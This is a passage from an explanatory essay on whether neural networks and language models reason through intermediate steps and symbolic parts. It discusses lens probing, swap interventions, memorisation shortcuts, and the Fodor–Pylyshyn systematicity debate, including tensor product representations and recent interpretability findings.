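The method was less reliable for some other facts. Changing Ireland to Tunisia changed the capital from "Dublin" to "Tunis" and the currency code from "EUR" to "TND", but the model gave the wrong internet domain and calling code. In a longer chain, changing Denmark to Jamaica changed the airport code for the capital from "CPH" to "SIN" instead of the correct "KIN".

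### Shortcuts and unreadable steps

A model can answer a two-step question correctly without working through the steps or having memorised that question. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The intermediate step is the year, 1984, and the answer is the United States. A model may give that answer just because her name and the country often occur together in its training data. It could also answer correctly by associating that type of question with a common answer.

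Biran and colleagues checked for such shortcuts by deleting part of each query. If a model still answers "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is", it may not need both steps. They removed such queries, which made up about 10% to 14% of the total, depending on the model.

The check can be wrong in both directions. A model might infer the missing word "performer" and then compute the answer properly, yet still fail the check. A model that has memorised the whole phrase "the spouse of the performer of Imagine" might fail to answer when any word is missing, and so pass the check without computing the intermediate step.

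Conversely, a model may compute the intermediate step in a form that the lens can't read. Biran and colleagues could identify people and places from vectors in early layers, even where projecting the same vectors onto the vocabulary didn't put the names among the top words. Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens, which researchers train to match a model's final output, tends to skip the intermediate step and show the answer too early.

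The logit lens may work better for antonyms than for directors' names, because Khandelwal and Pavlick had to represent each value by its first token. An antonym is usually a single ordinary word. For the director of *Cape Fear*, the first token is probably just "Martin", and a model could represent Scorsese without being likely to produce that word next. Their second lens gave broadly similar results, so this problem is less likely to explain the whole difference, but the direct signature for films is still weak evidence that the model skipped the director.

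### Deciding between a computed and a memorised answer

Suppose a model correctly gives 1971 for *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas*. A researcher could test whether it used the author as follows:

1. Ask separately for the book's author and for John Boyne's birth year. If the model can't answer both, it probably didn't compute 1971 from them.
2. Remove the title from the question, then restore it and remove the word "author". If the model still answers 1971, it may be using a shortcut.
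3. Look for "John Boyne" at every layer and position with more than one lens. Finding the name makes a two-step computation more plausible, but not finding it settles little.
4. Replace the representation of Boyne with that of George Orwell, who was born in 1903, and leave the rest of the vector alone. Orwell's representation should come from prompts that don't involve his birth year, so that it is less likely to carry "1903" with it.
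5. Make the same replacement with a question about the author's country of birth. The answer should change from Ireland to India. If only the year changes, the replacement may have carried the year and not the author.
6. Replace the representation of Boyne with an average over many authors, and check whether the model still answers 1971.

The fourth and sixth steps together give the most information:

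| Answer with Orwell swapped in | Answer with an average author | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1903 | Not 1971 | The model computes the year from the author |
| 1903 | 1971 | The model can compute the year from the author, but also has another route to it |
| 1971 | 1971 | The model has memorised the year, or the swap missed the form in which it represents the author |
| 1971 | Not 1971 | The average vector probably damaged something else |
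| Neither year | Either | The swap disrupted the model without giving it a usable new author |

If the answer is 1971 in both cases, changing a fact may help distinguish the two explanations. Yang and colleagues point out that if a model recalls the answer to a two-step question as a whole, changing one underlying fact won't change that answer. A researcher could train the model to give a false birth year for Boyne, such as 1950, using sentences that don't mention the book. If the model then also gives 1950 when asked for the birth year of the book's author, it is computing the year from the author.

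If it still gives 1971 for the book, the result is harder to interpret. The model may have memorised the year together with the title. But if Biran and colleagues are right that the second step takes place in later layers, the model may need a second copy of Boyne's birth year in those layers, and the training may have changed only the first copy.

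## What a missing link would imply for symbolic reasoning in networks

Whether a network uses "oval" to recognise a dax, or an author to find a birth year, matters to an old dispute about whether networks can reason with symbols. In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that systematic thought depends on the parts of a representation affecting how the whole is processed. If they were right, a network whose representations lack this property can't explain how people think, even if it names pictures accurately.

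### The systematicity argument

Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property systematicity, and their argument from it goes roughly like this:

1. Human thought is systematic. Nobody seems able to think one of these thoughts but not the other.
2. Classical systems, which operate on structured symbols as computer programs do, explain why. Their representation of "John loves Mary" contains the symbols "John", "loves" and "Mary", and their operations respond to the arrangement of those symbols. A system with these symbols and operations can also represent "Mary loves John".
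3. A network without such parts could learn either thought without the other, so it doesn't explain why the two go together.
4. The mind is therefore a classical system. The brain may be a network that implements this system, but then the symbols explain the thinking, and the network explains only how the brain runs them.

Russin and colleagues present this as a dilemma for anyone who models the mind as a network. Either the network fails to behave systematically, or it succeeds by implementing a symbolic system and is therefore not an alternative to symbolic models.

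Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) write in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* that systematic behaviour without systematic representations would effectively overcome Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. A network would be such a case if it handled new combinations as well as people do, but its representations of the parts had no effect on its answers. So anyone who wants networks to replace symbolic theories should hope that the link is missing. Lovering and Pavlick's encoders don't provide such a case, because their classifiers learned all 18 classes in training and never had to handle a new combination.

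In arguing against networks, Fodor and Pylyshyn discuss one with a single node per concept and add that nothing changes if each node is spread over many units. Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, objects that this reasoning would apply to every network, including those that implement a symbolic machine, which everyone agrees can be systematic. Chalmers thinks the mistake is to assume that a concept always occupies the same units in the same way.

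Some readers avoid the contradiction by taking the argument to be about all non-classical systems, whether or not they are networks. Chalmers replies that the argument then assumes what it should prove, that only systems with classical parts can build meanings from parts. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* agrees that the original argument fails but defends that argument's conclusion against the counterexamples, including Chalmers's own.

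### Multiplying parts by roles

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed the best-known counterexample, the tensor product representation. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026), which Smolensky co-wrote, explains how it works. Each part, or filler, has a vector, and so does each role it can play. The network multiplies every number in each filler's vector by every number in its role's vector, then adds up the results for all the parts.

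For example, let John be (1, 4) and Mary be (2, 1). Let the role of lover be (1, 1) and the role of loved one be (1, −1). Leaving out the verb, the calculation is:

| | Vector |
|---|---|
| John as lover | (1, 1, 4, 4) |
| Mary as loved one | (2, −2, 1, −1) |
| Sum: "John loves Mary" | (3, −1, 5, 3) |
| Same method: "Mary loves John" | (3, 1, 5, −3) |

Without the roles, both sentences would have the vector (3, 5), the sum of the two names.

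We can find who does the loving in "John loves Mary" by multiplying each pair of numbers by the lover role, adding the products, and dividing by 2. This gives (3 − 1)/2 = 1 and (5 + 3)/2 = 4, which is John's vector. The same steps with the other role give (3 + 1)/2 = 2 and (5 − 3)/2 = 1, which is Mary's. A linear procedure can recover every part exactly as long as no role vector is a linear combination of the others.

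Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that this isn't enough. A classical system can't token "John loves Mary" without also tokening "John", just as nobody can write the sentence without writing the name. In the example, the four units hold 3, −1, 5 and 3, and neither John's 4 nor Mary's 2 is among them. Fodor and McLaughlin concluded that the parts of such a vector are only "imaginary", and that something that isn't there can't cause anything.

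They have a point, because anyone can split a sum in endless ways. The vector (3, −1, 5, 3) is also (1, 0, 0, 0) plus (2, −1, 5, 3), and nobody would call those two its parts. But the rest of the network can make one split special. Suppose a later layer multiplies by the lover role to recover the lover. Replace John with Bill, whose vector is (5, 0), by subtracting (1, 1, 4, 4) and adding (5, 5, 0, 0). The result is (7, 3, 1, −1). The later layer then outputs Bill as the lover, and Mary is still the loved one. An arbitrary split wouldn't allow such an orderly change.

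This network has a same-layer link by the standard of a swap intervention, although no units represent only John. It also has a cross-layer link, because it computes the sentence's vector from the vector for John. Fodor and McLaughlin's requirement seems too strict for a claim about causes. For example, a recording of an orchestra doesn't store the violin separately, but changing the violin's contribution changes what listeners hear.

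Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, describes the proposal as a claim that vectors encode classical trees, and still rejects it as a solution.

### Using parts without extracting them

In 1990, the philosopher Tim van Gelder distinguished two kinds of compositionality that the classical view had combined. In concatenative compositionality, the representation of a whole contains the representations of its parts, as a written sentence contains its words. Functional compositionality requires only reliable, general procedures for building the whole from its parts and recovering the parts from the whole. Van Gelder argued that a system can build meanings from parts without concatenative compositionality.

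Gödel numbers, which logicians use to turn a formula into a single number, show how a representation can encode parts without containing them. Let John be 1, "loves" be 2 and Mary be 3, and use these numbers in word order as exponents of the first three primes. "John loves Mary" becomes 2¹ × 3² × 5³ = 2,250, and "Mary loves John" becomes 2³ × 3² × 5¹ = 360. Factoring 2,250 recovers all three words in order, even though the number isn't made of three smaller symbols.

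This code could easily fail a test like `is_causal`. If Bill is 4, changing John to Bill multiplies the sentence's number by 2³, whatever the rest of the sentence is. But the amount this adds is 15,750 for "John loves Mary" and different for almost every other sentence. A researcher who looked for one fixed direction for "John" wouldn't find it, even if the system used John's identity all the time.

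Van Gelder's condition that the parts can be recovered from the whole is close to what a successful probe establishes, so meeting it doesn't guarantee a same-layer link. His other condition, that the whole can be produced from its parts, does imply a cross-layer link if the network itself produces the whole that way.

Chalmers addressed the question of use in an experiment first published in 1990. He took sentences such as "John loves Michael" and their passive forms, such as "Michael is loved by John". With five words for each position, there were 125 sentences of each kind. One network learned to compress each sentence into 13 numbers and reconstruct it from them. A second network learned from 75 pairs to turn the 13 numbers for an active sentence into those for its passive form. When he tested it on the 50 remaining active sentences, all 50 outputs decoded to the correct passive. The reverse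 transformation was equally accurate.

A network that had memorised the 75 pairs couldn't have done this. Chalmers concludes that the second network used the structure of the sentences directly, without first extracting the words. He takes this as a counterexample to Fodor and McLaughlin, and as evidence that the network doesn't implement a classical system, which would have to take the sentence apart first.

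The first conclusion is better supported than the second. Smolensky's code shows how such a transformation might work. In the example above, reversing the signs of the second and fourth numbers turns "John loves Mary" into "Mary loves John". This works for any two names and never produces John's vector. But the result still depends on John, because replacing him with Bill before the sign change would put Bill in the result. A network can therefore skip the extraction and still have a same-layer link.

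Chalmers didn't edit the 13 numbers, so his experiment doesn't show how they represent each word. A researcher could change "John" to another name in the compressed sentence and check whether the decoded passive changes to match. The test was also small. Every sentence had the same form, and training used more than half of them. Chalmers acknowledges that people don't learn this way.

### Whether systematicity has to be a law

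Fodor and McLaughlin's second objection was that systematicity seems to be a law of human thought, so a theory should explain why it has to hold. Building a network that happens to be systematic isn't enough. Someone could wire a network so that it can represent "a loves b" only if it can represent "b loves a", but the same kind of network could equally well tie "a loves b" to some unrelated thought. Hadley pointed out that if this analysis is right, it is doubtful that any other network of the time would do better than Smolensky's.

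Chalmers replies that a differently wired brain might not be systematic either, and that the relevant question is whether a system would still be systematic if it had developed in different circumstances. He accepts that nobody had yet shown this for networks. According to Russin and colleagues, Hadley also thought the demand was too strong, since someone could program a classical system to be unsystematic.

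Editing a single trained network cannot settle this, because the question is about what training reliably produces. Answering it requires many networks, trained from different starting points and on different data. *On being systematically connectionist* reported in 1994 that no major defender of the classical view was known to have conceded in print that networks could explain systematicity in a non-classical way.

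### What a missing link could mean

Suppose a researcher removes or swaps a part and the answer for the whole stays the same. There are at least four possible explanations, and they predict different results in further tests:

| Explanation | New combinations | A better edit in the last layer | An edit in an earlier layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first edit missed the part | The network handles them | The answer changes to match | The answer changes to match |
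| An earlier layer combined the parts into a separate symbol | It handles them if one general step does the combining | Nothing changes | The symbol and the answer change to match |
| The network stores the whole as a template | It fails unless they resemble familiar ones | No consistent change | An edit that works for one class fails for others |
| The network codes part and whole together, without separate parts | It handles them | The answer changes only if the edit takes the rest of the whole into account | The answer changes if the parts are still separate there |

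The column on new combinations requires a different task from Lovering and Pavlick's. "Dax" is an arbitrary name, so even a perfect symbolic system couldn't name a class it had never seen. The researcher could instead train a network to describe each picture in three words, omit the clean horizontal ovals from the training data, and then check whether the network describes them correctly.

If the edit didn't remove the network's representation of the part, the result is not evidence against symbolic reasoning. This is a serious possibility for the 2022 result, because a single round of INLP can leave much of that representation behind.

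It is harder to judge whether a separate symbol fits Fodor's criteria. Lovering and Pavlick say this depends on whether tokening the composite entails tokening "oval", as it must in a classical system. In this network, a researcher might be able to switch on the late symbol for "dax" while the earlier layers represent rectangles, so the whole could occur without its parts. But symbolic programs do something similar when they compute a result, store it under a short name and discard the steps. A late symbol with no parts is compatible with symbolic reasoning in earlier layers, as long as the combining step is general. A network that had learned 18 separate combining steps would have little advantage over one with 18 templates.

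A template would show that the network doesn't compose this concept, but not that it can't reason with symbols at all. As an atomist, Fodor could accept such a concept, and the network might still combine it with others to represent "a red dax above a blick". Templates for whole sentences would be much stronger evidence against symbolic reasoning, because Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument is about thoughts like "John loves Mary".

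The two sides disagree only about the last explanation. A network of this kind would have the abilities that systematicity requires, and the parts would affect its answers, but it wouldn't contain them as a classical system does. Chalmers would count it as an alternative to symbolic systems. A classicist could say either that it implements one or that its parts aren't real causes. Further results from editing the network wouldn't settle this, because both sides could agree on what every edit does and still disagree about how much a network must have in common with a symbolic system to count as implementing it.

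### A neutral test that needs internal edits

Lovering and Pavlick wanted their tests to be neutral about implementation, so that it shouldn't matter whether a system stores vectors or symbols. They place the question at what the neuroscientist David Marr called the computational level. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, explain that this level concerns the problem a system solves and the ideal solution, while the algorithmic level concerns the representations and processes the system uses to approximate that solution.

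`is_grounded` is the only one of the four tests that needs only pictures and answers. The others require access to the network's internals, and the choice of which probes and edits to allow can determine the result. For example, all five encoders failed with one round of INLP, but with an edit that removed every trace of layout, even the system with 18 templates would pass.

The test has to limit which edits count, and any limit assumes something about how the network stores its concepts. Lovering and Pavlick partly accept this, since they treat the ablation method as part of the system under test and say that after a failure they can't tell whether the representation or the ablation was at fault. But most people who ask whether a network reasons with symbols want to know about the network alone.

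In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, Chalmers proposes that a physical system implements a computation when each formal state of the computation corresponds to a type of physical state, and those physical states cause one another in the pattern the computation specifies. By this definition, a claim that a network implements a symbolic system is a claim about the network's internal causes, so a test of it must check how the symbols affect one another, whatever they are made of.

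The practical solution is to say in advance which edits are allowed and why. For example, a researcher might require the same shift to turn "horizontal" into "vertical" in every class. A failure would then be evidence against that kind of code, not against symbolic reasoning in general.

### Where researchers stand now

Russin and colleagues argue that today's networks plausibly can behave systematically, contrary to the first half of the dilemma. They credit better architectures and metalearning, in which a network trains on many small learning problems and gets better at learning new ones. They suggest that training a language model on large amounts of text has a similar effect. But they report that many current networks, including some transformers, still fail tests of systematic behaviour.

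Psychologists have taken the way people combine ideas, produce new sentences and learn quickly as evidence that minds use symbols. Griffiths and colleagues, who include Pavlick and McCoy, conclude that this behaviour no longer supports that inference, because neural networks now do these things too. They cite a finding that about 67% of the sentences GPT-2 produced had a syntactic structure that no sentence in its training data shared. They admit that networks still have gaps, such as changing their behaviour when someone misspells a word, but point out that people aren't perfectly systematic either.

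Griffiths and colleagues think symbolic systems remain useful for describing the problems that minds and networks solve, partly because the networks learn from language, code and mathematics, which are symbolic. A missing link would therefore matter less than it did to Fodor. A network could closely approximate a symbolic system without containing something that corresponds to each symbol. Griffiths and colleagues expect the truth to lie somewhere between networks that simply implement symbolic systems and networks so different that theories of the mind should drop symbols. They say that settling the question requires a better account of when one system implements another.

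Vegner and colleagues think the field focuses too much on behaviour. Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim was about representations, but most benchmarks check only a model's answers, which it can often get right by using shortcuts. Failures can also mislead. On COGS, a test of translating sentences into logical formulas, other researchers changed details of the output format without changing what the formulas meant, and the same models did much better on new structures.

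McCurdy and colleagues (2024) asked language researchers how far they agreed with a definition of "compositional behaviour" as a model's tendency to get a whole right, given that it gets the parts right. Vegner and colleagues also criticise this definition because it ignores the model's training data, so it can't distinguish recombining the parts from repeating a whole that appeared in training. A model that had memorised 1971 as the author's birth year for *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* would satisfy the definition as long as it could also give the author's name and, given his name, his birth year.

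The evidence about representations is mixed. The case most like Lovering and Pavlick's comes from Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), who trained a transformer on tasks built by recombining hidden variables. They could read the variables from the transformer's activations, but the transformer didn't use them on new kinds of combination, and it failed. It succeeded only after they added a second network that received the variables as an explicit input. In the original transformer, both the link and the systematic behaviour were missing, as Fodor and Pylyshyn would have predicted.

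Most tests are too easy to support the arguments based on them. Hadley called a system weakly systematic if it can handle new combinations of words it has already seen in the same positions, and strongly systematic if it can also handle words in new positions. Vegner and colleagues argue that pictures that vary in a few separate properties can test only the weak kind. Lovering and Pavlick's pictures have the same limitation because "oval" is always a shape and never a layout, so even a perfect score on new combinations of their properties would not show strong systematicity.

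The most direct recent answer to Fodor and McLaughlin comes from McCoy and colleagues. They tested whether ordinary networks learn something like Smolensky's code without anyone designing it in. Their method, called DISCOVER, trains a simple model to imitate a network's vectors using the formula

W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b,

where fᵢ and rᵢ are the vectors for each filler and its role, ⊗ is the multiplication in the earlier example, and W and b stretch, rotate and shift the result. They then put the imitation in place of the network's own vector and check whether the output stays the same.

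They report that the code stays largely the same in small networks of three types and in seven language models. When they edited the vectors to move "clever" from the subject to the object in "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the language model behaved as if the sentence had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". This is evidence of a same-layer link for parts whose arrangement matters, which the dax pictures can't provide. The code also appears in several types of network, which suggests that ordinary training often produces it and so begins to answer the demand for a law.

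In another test, McCoy and colleagues fitted DISCOVER to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, and DISCOVER still predicted the vectors for sentences in which "scientist" was the subject. They conclude that the networks combine fillers and roles systematically. This is good evidence that a network represents "scientist as subject" in a regular way and not as a separate concept. But the test withheld such sentences only from DISCOVER. The ordinary text used to train a language model almost certainly includes many of them, so the result doesn't show that the model could handle a word in a role that the word never had in training.

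Fodor could also have replied that these networks simply implement a symbolic system, as he and Pylyshyn said a successful network would. McCoy and colleagues would agree with much of that. They conclude that symbolic structure is important for intelligent behaviour, because networks learn to use it without being designed to.

### Networks that compose only some of the time

Language models seem to compute the intermediate step in some tasks and skip it in others, so the question of whether networks reason with symbols may not have a single answer, even for one model. A model that sometimes skips the step may still reason symbolically, because systematicity is about what a system can do rather than how it reaches each answer. People who have memorised that 7 × 8 is 56 can still multiply 38 by 47, and many computer programs save results to avoid recomputing them.

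A model that gives the birth year of a film's director without representing the director may still have a two-step method that it doesn't need for that film. Researchers can test this with a question whose answer the model can't have memorised, such as one about an invented film whose director it has learned about separately. If they can then read the director from the model's activations, and replacing that representation with another director's changes the year, the model had probably memorised its direct answers for famous films. If the model fails even though it can recall each fact separately, it probably never had a general method for that task.

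The compositionality gap is a bigger problem. Fodor and Pylyshyn also held that people who can draw one inference of a certain form can generally draw others of the same form. A model that combines an antonym with its translation but often can't combine two facts it knows doesn't fit that description well. As Biran and colleagues suggest, it might have the necessary parts but be unable to use them in time. It would then have symbolic parts but only a limited ability to reason with them.
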